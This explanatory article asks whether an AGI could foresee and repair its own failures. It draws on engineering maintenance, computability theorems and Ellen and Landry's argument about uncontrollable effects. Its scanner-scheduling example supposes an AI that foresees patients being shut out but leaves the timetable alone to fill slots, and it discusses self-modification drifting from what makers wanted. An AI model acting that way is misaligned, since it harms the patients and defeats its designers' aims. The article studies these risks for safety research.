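# Whether an AGI could foresee its own failures and repair them in time

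## What it means to foresee a failure and to repair it in time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can act competently across most domains, as a capable adult can. Such a system might do a great deal of work without close supervision, so it matters how well it could handle its own failures. It would need foresight, the ability to predict how it will go wrong, and repair, the ability to correct those faults before they do damage. An AGI might have only one of these abilities, since it could predict a fault that it has no way to correct, or know how to correct a fault without being able to predict when it will occur.

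Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose testing for it with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that bar, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It favours definitions based on learning because they provide a measure, which is how fast a system adapts to a new task. The term has become even looser in public use, as Musser (2026) notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society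 pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

The AGI at issue keeps learning while it works and can change its own code, hardware or weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). These two properties matter more for self-repair than test scores do. Today's systems cannot freely modify themselves, according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence. So nobody has such an AGI to experiment on, and evidence about one has to come from theory, present models and other complicated systems that people have had to keep from failing.

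### Failure modes, foresight and self-models

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can produce an outcome that its designers, or the system itself, would count as a failure. The term comes from engineering. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives as examples a valve that does not open, an engine that does not start and a software timer that runs out too early. These examples describe the function that was lost. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Failure Mode* distinguishes failure modes by cause, so a motor-driven pump that fails to run because its shaft has seized has a different failure mode from one that fails to run because a circuit breaker is faulty. Someone who predicts only that the pump will stop can keep a spare ready, but to repair the pump she has to know whether the fault is in the shaft or the circuit breaker.

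Foresight here means predicting a failure mode before the failure happens, and specifically enough to act on. "The boiler is losing pressure and will cut out within a week" meets this standard, while "something in this house will break this winter" is true but too vague to be useful. How specific a prediction must be depends on what one can do with it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Guide to Developing and Sustaining Preventive Maintenance Programmes* (2009), written for military aircraft, includes tasks that replace or restore a part before it reaches a set age. For these tasks, engineers need to know how the chance of failure changes with age, but not which particular part would have failed next. Other maintenance is done only when engineers find what the guide calls a potential failure, a measurable symptom that a loss of function is imminent.

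Some faults give no such symptom. The guide defines a hidden failure as one that the crew cannot notice during its normal duties. A smoke alarm with a flat battery, for example, seems fine until there is a fire. Maintenance crews handle hidden failures by scheduling checks for things that have already broken. An AGI with seldom-used safeguards would need similar checks, since a lack of warning signs from an idle safeguard is very little evidence that it works.

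A self-model is whatever a system uses to represent its own workings and behaviour. Somebody who knows that she makes mistakes after midnight has a self-model, even if she knows nothing about the neurons responsible. It lets her predict the mistakes and avoid them by going to bed earlier, but it would not help a surgeon fix their cause in her brain. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that present AIs are no better placed, because they understand their own weights no more than people understand their own neurons.

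A system's talk about itself also reveals little about its self-model. In the summer of 2025 the same writers asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it said it would like better memory across conversations and a finer grasp of ambiguity and emotion. They gave the answer little weight because language models will also claim to be hungry. Forecasts that come true are better evidence of a self-model than fluent descriptions are. Whenever an AGI learned something or modified itself, its self-model would be out of date until it revised the model, a problem the midnight worker mostly avoids.

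### Warning time, repair time and stopgaps

Warning time is the time between a usable prediction or detection of a failure and the damage the failure would do. Fire engineers use a similar measure, the time available for escape, which depends on when somebody detects a fire and when conditions become hazardous. Cooper and Stroup's *Calculating Available Safe Egress Time (ASET)* describes a computer program that estimates both moments by simulating a growing fire. Designers then compare the time available with the time occupants need to get out, as the trade site BDCnetwork explains in *How performance-based egress solutions help maintain the integrity of building designs*.

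Repair time is the time needed to diagnose a fault and to design, test and install a correction. For a car with failing brakes, this includes finding the cause, waiting for the part, fitting it and test-driving the car. A stopgap is an action that delays the damage without removing the fault, such as pausing or isolating a system, or turning off the water to a leaking pipe. In computer security, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes containing an intrusion, for instance by switching off a service at once, from eradicating it and recovering, which often takes weeks or months.

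These terms give a simple test. Let *W* be the warning time and *R* the repair time. A system repairs a foreseen failure in time only if

*R* < *W*,

or, where a stopgap delays the damage by a further time *D*, only if

*R* < *W* + *D*.

Somebody has to apply the stopgap before *W* runs out. Suppose that a leak will bring down a ceiling in 6 hours and that a plumber needs 48 hours to come with the right part, so the repair would be too late. Closing the stopcock takes two minutes. If the household can manage without water for three days, that adds 72 hours to the original 6, and the plumber arrives with 30 hours to spare. In the meantime the household has to use buckets and buy takeaway meals, much as pausing an AI system would mean lost work for its users. A system that must apply the stopgap to itself has a further problem, because the fault may be in the part that would apply it.

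In the car industry, the international standard ISO 26262 defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. A car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that interval. Because the interval starts when the fault occurs, slower detection leaves less time to react. If a hazard can follow in 500 milliseconds and detection takes 200, the mechanism has 300 left. Predicting the fault before it occurs gives the mechanism more than the full 500, which is the practical advantage of foresight over quick detection.

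The end of the interval is harder to determine than the start. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, report that engineers can record definitively when a fault began but judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. To address this, they calculate a hazard score from 0 to 100 using factors such as proximity, relative speed, road conditions and visibility. Engineers choose a threshold, inject a fault, time how long the score takes to cross the threshold, and keep the shortest interval for each hazard. An AGI's mistakes might do their harm slowly or far from the system, and then somebody would have to choose the threshold with much less evidence. Whether a repair came "in time" would depend partly on that choice.

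Warning time also depends on how often inspections take place. The Ministry of Defence guide defines the propagation life of a crack as the period in which it grows from a detectable size to a critical one, at which the part can no longer bear 80 per cent of its design ultimate load. If this takes ten weeks and inspectors come every four, a crack that becomes detectable just after a visit will grow for nearly four weeks before anybody sees it, leaving little more than six before it becomes critical. According to Maintworld's *Maximizing the P-F Interval Through Condition-Based Maintenance*, the time between the latest inspection and the failure must be long enough to prioritise, plan and carry out the maintenance. An AGI could presumably inspect itself far more often than a crew can inspect an aircraft, which would help with the faults it knew how to look for.

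### Four cases

Suppose an AI system schedules appointments for a hospital scanner that runs day and night. When the clocks go back in autumn, the hour between one and two in the morning occurs twice, and a software fault gives two patients the same slot.

If the system never predicted the clash, the failure is unforeseen, and only luck or a quick-thinking nurse will limit the damage. If it predicts the clash at 12:50 and a safe correction takes an hour to write and test, it has foreseen the failure too late. A stopgap, such as a message asking the second patient to wait, might still prevent harm that night. A failure that nobody knows how to repair also counts as foreseen too late, however early the forecast, because its repair time is infinite.

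When all goes well, the system finds the fault in September, corrects the code, tests it on a copy of the appointment book and has the repair in place before the clocks change. Success is hard to confirm, because an uneventful night may also follow an unnecessary repair made after a false alarm, or a fault that did no harm because the two patients affected both failed to turn up. Counting accidents alone will therefore not show how many failures a system has foreseen.

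In the remaining case, the system foresees a failure and has time to repair it, but does not consider it a failure. Suppose the designers reward the system for filling appointment slots. It correctly predicts that its six o'clock appointments will shut out patients who depend on the first bus, but it leaves the timetable alone because other patients fill the slots. The doctors would call this a failure. *If Anyone Builds It* states the general point that an AI that fixes its own flaws will do so according to its current conception of a flaw. Its self-improvements may even lead away from what its makers wanted. For example, an AI that began with something like human curiosity might decide on reflection to replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. In such a case, *R* may be tiny and *W* enormous, but that difference does not protect against the failure.

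From outside, a failure that the system never foresaw can look exactly like one that it foresaw and accepted, because in both cases the damage occurs and no correction follows. Investigators can tell the two apart only if they have a trustworthy record of what the system predicted. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better forecasting would have helped the patients with the double booking, but not the people waiting for the bus, because the system had already foreseen that failure and accepted it.

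### Predicting an output, a success and an effect

The word "foresight" also covers forecasts of different things. When a nurse asks an AI assistant for the dose of a drug, the assistant might predict its own output, such as that it will answer "10 milligrams". It might predict its success at the task, which is whether 10 milligrams is the right answer. Or it might predict the effects of its answer, which include what the nurse will do with it and what will then happen to the patient.

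Someone can predict a system's outputs without knowing whether they are correct. An engineer with the circuit diagram of a faulty pocket calculator can work out that it will show 381 for 17 times 23, but to know that the answer should be 391 she needs arithmetic, which she can't learn from the diagram. Someone can also know how often outputs are correct without being able to predict them. A weather forecaster who keeps records may know that it rains on eight in ten of the days for which she predicts rain, and still have no idea what she will predict for a week from Tuesday.

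A computer program can always predict its own output by computing it, if the computation finishes, but this gives no warning because the prediction arrives with the output. A useful prediction requires either a shortcut or a test run in a setting where the output can do no harm. Theorems in logic and computer science limit how general such shortcuts can be, and a test run is reliable only to the extent that it resembles real use, including inputs that the system has not yet received.

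The effects of an AGI's actions are even harder to predict from its internal workings. A correct dose may harm a patient who is taking another medicine that the nurse forgot to mention, and the assistant could not discover that medicine by examining itself. In *What if alignment is not enough*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant argues that even a superintelligent system could not predict all the relevant consequences of its actions, because its sensors and actuators would be limited and noisy and its models would have to simplify. He expects the errors to grow as the system affects more of the world and has more feedback loops to account for. Another participant adds that a model may be accurate about everything it includes and still omit the factor that turns out to matter.

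This argument rests on general principles rather than measurements, and it rules out only complete prediction, which is more than foresight requires. The dispensing assistant has to recognise, often enough and early enough, which consequences of its answer would do serious harm, and sometimes asking about other medicines is sufficient. It is hard to say in general how far short of complete prediction foresight can fall, since the system may not know beforehand which consequences would do serious harm.

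Present models give some reason to expect uneven ability across the three kinds of forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues find that current AIs are narrower than well-educated people overall but far better than them at some specific tasks. Their finding concerns skills such as reading and writing rather than self-prediction, so it does not establish whether a model that is good at one kind of forecast will be good at the others. Still, it is a reason to test each ability separately rather than infer one from another.

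### The main positions

Writers on AI safety disagree about how well an AGI could foresee and repair its own failures. Some hold that adequate correction is impossible because it would require more control over the system's effects than any system can have. Others, including a critic in *What if alignment is not enough*, answer that a capable system can keep failures rare with margins and backups. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a capable system would repair only what it regards as flaws, a problem that would remain even if every forecast were right and every repair were instant.

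## What theorems say about a machine that predicts or changes itself

Part of the case that an AGI could not foresee all its own failures rests on mathematical proof. Since the 1930s, logicians and computer scientists have shown that no general method can answer certain questions about machines, including some that a machine might need to answer about itself. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, for example, use such theorems in a wider argument that an AGI could not control its own effects. The classical proofs are sound, but they rule out methods that work for every possible program or are guaranteed never to be wrong. An AGI without such a method could still foresee most of the failures that matter.

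### A machine that does the opposite of what it predicts

A hypothetical machine will light either a red lamp or a green lamp at noon. A prediction program inside the machine has to announce by 11:59 which lamp it will be, and a circuit reads the announcement and lights the other one. The program will therefore be wrong, however fast it runs and however much information it has about the circuit.

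Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, a name that goes back to an 1891 proof by Georg Cantor. To prove a theorem about all prediction programs, they have to build a contrary machine for each program and let the program examine a complete description of that machine. The machine needs its own description too. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can reconstruct its own full text, so the machine doesn't have to store a copy of itself that contains another copy, and so on without end. An English instruction can do something similar: *write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who obeys it ends up with a copy of the whole instruction. The prediction program therefore fails even with complete information about the machine.

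*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a design for a laboratory experiment. A single photon enters an interferometer, a device that splits light between two paths and recombines it, and a program forecasts which of two detectors will click. A controller then adjusts one path so that the photon reaches the other detector. The photon has to stay in flight until the program has made its forecast and the adjustment has settled. Lamps would work as well, so quantum mechanics is not essential.

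The preprint adds a deadline and a buildable device to an old argument. Without the deadline, a program could avoid error by never answering. The deadline also makes the result more relevant to an AGI, whose forecasts of failure have deadlines too. Tossing a coin doesn't help the program, since the controller reads the result of the toss and does the opposite.

Wani and colleagues stress that their result describes the worst case, and that a program may still be highly accurate on ordinary tasks. The contradiction arises only where a system can analyse its own description and use the result to control the same run. They call a design "Gödel-safe" if it prevents the self-analysis from controlling that run. Such a design may still react to its sensors during a run, and it may record its self-analysis or use it to adjust later runs. Real-time error correction in quantum computers already works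 this way.

A Gödel-safe design cuts the connection that an AGI needs to examine itself and correct a fault before it does harm. If the AGI has to wait for the next run, the wait adds to its repair time, and the correction may come too late.

A less drastic way out is to make a conditional forecast. A doctor who warns a patient of a heart attack is not a bad forecaster if the patient changes his diet and stays well, because she predicted what would happen without the change. An AGI could likewise predict that it will fail unless somebody alters a certain piece of code. The diagonal argument does not show that this forecast must be wrong, because the forecast concerns a run in which nobody acts on it.

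An opponent can have the same effect as a contrary machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) discusses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If a player follows a fixed rule, an opponent with enough computing power to model that player can win every round. Choosing at random lets the player win half the time, because the opponent must choose before seeing the player's coin. An AGI that faces attackers may therefore have to make some of its behaviour unpredictable, which could also make that behaviour harder for its own engineers to foresee.

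### Wolpert's limits on predicting anything else

An onlooker can predict the lamps by waiting for the announcement and naming the other colour. But Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* proves that no physical computer can correctly predict the future of every outside system before it happens, even when given that system's state.

The proof is a version of the liar paradox with two computers. Computer A must predict whether B will output "yes", and B must predict whether A will output "no". If A correctly outputs "yes", B also outputs "yes", which is wrong because A did not output "no". If A correctly outputs "no", B also outputs "no", which is wrong because A did output "no". At least one of them must therefore make a mistake. The result does not require either computer to reason about itself. It does assume that the universe could contain a second computer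 as powerful as the first, which seems safe for anything people could build.

This limit holds even for infinitely fast computers, for finite systems and for systems without chaos. It also holds if somebody gives the computer the right answer beforehand. For example, a woman who may say only yes or no cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Even if a friend correctly tells her that she will say yes, "yes" is still the wrong answer.

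*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends the argument to devices that observe and remember. Wolpert traces the limits to such a device being part of the universe it makes inferences about, so they do not depend on any particular law of physics. No device can infallibly predict everything about itself, because some questions concern the answer it is about to give.

Wolpert's results also cover control. No device can take any desired state of any feature of the world and infallibly bring it about, so repair has a theoretical limit, as foresight does. But these limits rule out only infallibility. A computer that foresaw every engine failure and every harmful dose, and went wrong only on questions about rival computers, would be fallible in Wolpert's sense but still an excellent safety system.

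### Rice's theorem and the checking of programs

Engineers might try to check a program once before it runs instead of predicting each action. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. His proof is another diagonal argument. For any supposed checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the output is "finishes" and stops if the output is "runs for ever", so the checker is wrong about that program.

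Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result from whether a program finishes to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never orders more than 20 milligrams" is one example. For any program X, one can write a dispensing program that first runs X and, if X finishes, orders 50 milligrams. The dispensing program is unsafe exactly when X finishes. A checker that judged every dispensing program correctly would therefore solve Turing's problem for every X, which is impossible.

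The theorem concerns what programs do, so it does not rule out checking how they are written, such as whether they exceed a hundred lines. It also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" but can still approve plainly safe programs, such as one that always prints "10 milligrams". Engineers could run only the programs their checker approves. They would reject some harmless programs, but no harmful one would get through, provided they checked the right property.

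Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas real computers have a finite amount. A checker could therefore, in principle, go through every state of a particular machine. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts this but points out that the search may take far too long to be practical. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

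He also argues against a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AGI to finite machines that always halt. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite configurations. This is an obstacle if the AGI might change into any configuration, but engineers who control which configuration comes next need to check only that one.

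### Löb's theorem and a machine's trust in its own proofs

A cautious self-modifying AGI might demand a mathematical proof that its next version will be safe. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, limits how far the AGI could rely on such proofs. The theorem applies to any formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof) strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can prove "if this system proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*.

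The theorem follows from an older result, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that system *F* proves "if *F* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Adding "*P* is false" to its axioms gives a larger system that can prove that *F* does not prove *P*. This amounts to the larger system proving its own consistency, because if adding "*P* is false" led to a contradiction, *F* would prove *P*. By Gödel's theorem, the larger system must therefore be inconsistent, which means that *F* proves *P*.

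An AGI that acts only when it has proved an action safe would face a problem if it tried to replace itself with a faster successor that uses the same axioms. It would not know in advance which actions the successor will consider, so to approve the successor it would need to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe. It could instead approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI.

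The successor may still be safe, because Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, not how often those proofs are correct. Mathematicians similarly trust arithmetic even though they cannot prove its consistency from its own axioms. The AGI could also check the successor's actions one at a time, or accept good evidence in place of a proof, but it would then have no guarantee that the successor is safe.

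### How far ahead a forecast can be trusted

Several recent preprints apply these classical results to intelligent machines. Referees may not have checked their proofs, and some add much more to the classical results than others.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that a system cannot in general compute how far ahead its own predictions will hold. He begins with chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially. If ε is the error in the first measurement, δ the largest error one can tolerate, λ the rate at which errors grow and *C* a constant, forecasts stay useful for at most about

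*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/*C*ε).

Warning time grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

This formula is standard in chaos theory. Ganguly also claims that no consistent reasoning system can compute the true horizon of its own predictions for every chaotic environment. He presents only the combination of incompleteness and chaos as new. His proof sketch links the question to Turing's halting problem but does not construct the link in detail.

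Even if the claim is correct, it rules out only a method that works for every environment. Forecasters who know how fast errors grow in a particular system can put that system's values into the formula. For safety, a cautious underestimate of how long forecasts hold is often enough. If an AGI knows that its forecasts for a cooling system hold for at least six hours, it can plan repairs accordingly, even if the forecasts would have held for nine.

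A second preprint deserves much less weight. In *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications*, Altman (2026) constructs a hierarchy of machines and argues that no family of programs can predict the whole of it. The proof uses Kleene's theorem to find a machine whose behavior differs from the prediction about it, like the machine with the lamps. But the proof assumes that every machine in its list finishes on time, while Kleene's theorem requires lists that include machines that never finish. Altman also uses the result to argue, in a few pages, that P is not equal to NP, which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science. Until experts confirm that claim, the paper adds nothing secure to the diagonal argument.

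### Whether safety survives a self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita also treats self-modification as a rule that takes any program and returns its next version. He proves that, for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step will change its safety status. The rule must depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and it must make at least one safe program unsafe. The theorem counts a program that never answers as unsafe, and the rule must not make such a program safe.

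The proof is short. Rice's theorem applies because "keeps its safety status after the next step" is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita describes his theorem as Rice's theorem "one level up". The application is correct and useful, but the impossibility comes from Rice's theorem.

He also claims, without support from the theorem, that no algorithm can tell whether safety will survive even when the present version is already known to be safe. His own example contradicts this. There, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a next version that keeps the program's answer to input zero but answers no other input. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "safety will not survive" is right about every program already known to be safe. No algorithm can decide, however,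 whether the present program in this example is safe.

The stronger claim does hold under some rules for self-modification. Suppose a harmless system stores a program X that it has never run, and its next version will run X and do damage if X finishes. A method that could tell in every such case whether the system stays harmless could also solve Turing's halting problem. The difficulty therefore depends on which modifications a system can make, which designers can partly control.

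Gumbau Mezquita overstates the case in concluding that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general. A hospital's AGI might keep revising how it chooses doses for as long as it runs, while code that it cannot alter caps every dose at 20 milligrams. A short proof would show that no revision can break the limit, and the AGI could remain as versatile as before in everything else. The more serious difficulty is writing down a requirement such as "do no serious harm to the patient", which is much harder to specify than a dose limit.

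Testing has a related weakness, because a perfect record on a finite set of tests cannot by itself guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates this with an endless series of versions of a system, each of which correctly handles every case tried so far and fails on the next. He does not suggest that such a series is likely to arise by accident.

He argues that having a second AGI supervise the first would not help either, because the second would need a supervisor too. His proof assumes that the supervisors also modify themselves, so it would not apply if engineers froze the supervisor's code. Rice's theorem implies that a frozen supervisor still could not judge every possible version of the first AGI correctly, but the supervisor could refuse any version it was unable to judge.

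He also points out that if checking a new version takes two hours and the system keeps working meanwhile, it acts for two hours on a modification that nobody has approved. Pausing during the check avoids this but loses two hours' work.

### Whether the ability to learn survives

An AGI that modifies itself might damage its ability to learn rather than its safety rules. It would then also become worse at predicting its failures. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, give an exact condition for avoiding this damage, under simplifying assumptions.

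Their work uses a standard guarantee from learning theory. With enough examples, a learner will very probably find a rule nearly as good as the best one available to it, whatever source the examples come from. Whether the guarantee holds depends on the capacity of the learner's set of rules, which theorists often measure by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of cases for which the set contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the temperature is above some threshold" can give either answer for a single temperature, but for two temperatures no such rule gives yes for the lower and no for the higher. Their VC dimension is therefore one. A learner with enough capacity to match any pattern can fit its past examples perfectly and still have no basis for predicting new ones.

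In classical theory, the guarantee of good predictions holds for a fixed set of rules if and only if the set's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, is finite. Wang and colleagues extend this to a learner that can change its own set of rules. The guarantee still holds if and only if one finite limit applies to the capacity of every set the learner could reach by modifying itself. A learner that can add capacity without limit loses the guarantee, even if each change looks like an improvement, and a better training method does not restore it.

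One proposed two-gate safeguard accepts a modification only if it improves performance on separate test data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap. With high probability, every accepted change brings a real improvement of at least a chosen amount τ. This also limits how many changes the system can accept. If its error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best attainable rate is 10 per cent, and every change must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point, the system can accept at most twenty changes. The cap may rise as more data arrive, so improvement need not stop there.

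In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a learner that kept adding capacity ended with a test loss, a measure of prediction error, of 0.409, while one that used the two gates reached 0.350. This fits the theory, though a small experiment cannot show how an AGI would fare. Large neural networks often predict well even when their capacity is too large for the classical guarantee to apply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the risk would build up over hundreds of self-modifications.

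The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, which is harder to satisfy. An AGI that acts on the world would alter its own future data. A system that changes a hospital's prescribing habits, for instance, will later learn from patients it has already affected. Moreover, the theorem guarantees accurate learning rather than good aims, so it would not help the scanner patients who depend on the first bus.

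### Living within the limits

Engineers can avoid many of these results by giving up generality where they don't need it. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, especially if she wrote it with the proof in mind. She can also limit self-modification to a short list of permitted changes, or require each new version to come with a proof that a simple checker can verify. Gumbau Mezquita regards both as sacrifices, since the AGI loses some useful changes along with the dangerous ones. Formal verification is also slow and expensive. These methods are still possible despite their drawbacks, and they might be well worth the sacrifice for a system that controls a reactor.

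Another answer is to accept an inexact self-model, since a perfect one would have to include itself, which seems to start an endless regress. Hibbard replies that an agent with limited experience and computing power will learn only an approximate model of itself, so the problem does not arise. His proposed agent records how well its past actions turned out and learns from this record to predict how well its next action will turn out, rather than simulating itself in full.

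An approximate prediction can also cover the effects of a modification. Hibbard cites Ferreira (2013), who found a rough relationship between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its playing strength. A designer can use this relationship to estimate the strength of an improved program before building it, without predicting any of its moves. An AGI could similarly learn that its error rate rises after a certain kind of update.

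Hibbard suggests a training stage in which designers impose upgrades and damage on the agent so that it can learn their effects before it is free to choose its own modifications. This would help with the kinds of damage the designers thought to include. For other kinds, he recommends estimating and reducing the probability that the agent will depart from its design, rather than waiting for a proof that it never will. He proves that an idealised agent with ample resources would not choose to change its own goals, but he notes that the proof does not cover agents that, like any real AGI, have limited resources and hardware that the outside world can alter.

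Probabilities also offer a partial answer to Löb's theorem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. In the long run, the algorithm comes to trust its later judgements. On the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more.

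The algorithm also copes well with statements that resemble the contrary machine, such as "today this reasoner gives this statement a probability below 50 per cent". A confident answer either way would be wrong, and the algorithm's probabilities for such statements approach 50 per cent over time. With this algorithm, a machine can reasonably trust its future self without a proof. However, these results hold only in the limit, with no practical bound on how long a user would have to wait, and the algorithm needs far too much computation for real use.

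A system can sometimes also manage with very little foresight by declining to act. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) describes a game in which acting on a safe turn prolongs a player's life, acting on a dangerous turn kills the player, and passing does neither. In one version, the safe turns are those with even or prime numbers. The player can survive for ever by acting only on even numbers, without being able to recognise a prime. An AGI that cannot predict the effects of an unfamiliar action might pass in the same way when waiting is harmless, but it could not do so while flying an aircraft.

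### How many failures a system would miss

The theorems rule out complete foresight, at least for a system that must answer every question about itself and its surroundings correctly and on time. But a proof that a predictor must fail in some cases does not show whether those cases make up a third of the ones it will meet or one in a trillion, or whether they would do any harm. An AGI might miss a dangerous fault every hour or only once in a thousand years, and either would be consistent with every theorem described here.

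With a constant 1 per cent chance each year of missing a fatal fault, a system has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. At 0.01 per cent, its chance is about 99 per cent. Eubanks points out that any constant risk, however small, makes survival for ever impossible, but a falling risk need not. In one of his examples, the risk shrinks by roughly two-fifths each year, so the total risk over all future time equals that of two and a half years at the starting level. If that level were 10 per cent a year, the system would have about a 77 per cent chance of never failing. He adds that a system which survives by its intelligence runs into trouble if it can modify itself, a problem he links to Turing's. An AGI's risk could fall, stay constant or rise as it changed itself, depending on how well it learned from its mistakes and how much its modifications disrupted what it had learned. Researchers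 can estimate these two factors only by observing actual systems.

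## The argument that an AGI cannot correct its own effects, and the replies

Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety, and his mentor Forrest Landry argue that an AGI's risk of failure would rise rather than fall as it changed itself, until disaster was practically certain. They think no AGI could correct enough of its own effects on the world to prevent this, even if it started with good aims. Most of the debate has taken place on web forums. Will Petillo set out the argument in nine steps in *What if alignment is not enough*, without endorsing it, and readers posted some of the best objections in the comments.

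Ellen uses "AGI" narrowly, to mean learning machinery that needs no people to run it, maintain it or make its spare parts. It would therefore include the necessary mines, chemical plants and chip factories. An economy that ran without any human workers would count. Petillo calls this usage "somewhat nonstandard" in his forum comments (*All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*). Much of the argument would not apply to an AGI that still depended on human technicians.

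Ellen uses "safe" to mean that somebody can guarantee a low chance of human extinction over the long term, which in practice is decades to centuries. He claims that nobody could ever give this guarantee, and that extinction would become ever closer to certain for as long as the AGI lasted. The second claim is much stronger, because extinction could be unlikely even if nobody could guarantee that it was. Ellen thinks the lack of a guarantee is by itself enough reason never to build an AGI.

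### Five steps of control

According to Ellen, an AGI that wants to keep its effects in line with its values has to repeat a five-step control loop. If it ran a chip factory beside a river, for example, it would have to sense what is in the waste water, model the river, simulate where the chemicals will go, compare the result with what it considers acceptable, and correct any problem, perhaps by closing a valve.

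Ellen sees limits at every step. Noisy sensors and simplified models, which make complete prediction impossible, also limit the first two steps. A simulation may be too slow, because some processes can't be simulated faster than they happen. The comparison requires the AGI to weigh unlike things, such as dead trout against a delayed delivery of pacemakers. Correction works only where the AGI has valves or motors, and by the time it acts, the pollution may be forty miles downstream.

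He adds that the losses multiply from step to step. He gives no figures, but if each of the five steps properly handled 90 per cent of the harmful effects that reached it, the whole process would properly handle about 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

However, a control loop runs repeatedly, so it can correct effects it missed earlier. A thermostat cannot predict that somebody will open a window, but it corrects the cold a few minutes later. If every pass through the loop caught 59 per cent of the remaining harmful effects, five passes would catch about 99 per cent. More passes would not help with a solvent that none of the factory's sensors can detect, or with harm that becomes irreversible before the second pass. Ellen's case therefore depends on enough effects staying undetectable or doing their damage very quickly.

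### Code that the AGI has yet to learn

Ellen gives another reason to doubt that an AGI can foresee its own behaviour. An AGI that keeps learning will acquire new code from inputs it has not yet received. To predict its behaviour, it would have to predict what it will learn from those inputs, how the new code will handle further inputs, and how its outputs will affect the world. Some of these effects will return through its sensors and change what it learns next. Ellen points out that if the AGI could predict all its inputs, it would have no reason to learn from them.

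This last point is correct, but it isn't enough to establish Ellen's conclusion. A woman can't know what tomorrow's newspaper will say, but she can be fairly sure that reading it won't make her commit arson. Ellen's argument depends on how much of an AGI's behaviour its inputs can change, which designers can partly decide, as with the unalterable cap on drug doses.

Ellen also doubts that an AGI could monitor its new code. He thinks monitoring all the effects of a piece of code takes more code than the piece itself, and the monitoring code has side effects too. A bigger AGI would have more difficulty, because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten parts can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, while twenty can form more than a million.

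Engineers cope with huge numbers of possible interactions by preventing most of them. Forty household appliances can be on or off in about a trillion combinations. Nobody tests them all, because fuses limit how much a faulty toaster can affect the freezer. Ellen doubts that such boundaries would hold inside a machine whose parts keep changing and reconnecting. He may be right about a machine that lets its parts connect freely, but an AGI that foresaw the problem could maintain boundaries between its parts.

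### Selection among the parts

The most distinctive part of Ellen and Landry's case is what they call substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon for a chip or living tissue for a person. They argue that the parts of an AGI would vary, because it would learn new code, assemble hardware with slight differences and connect old parts in new ways. Some variants would happen to affect the world in ways that helped them last or multiply. These would become more common over time, even if nobody, including the AGI, intended it.

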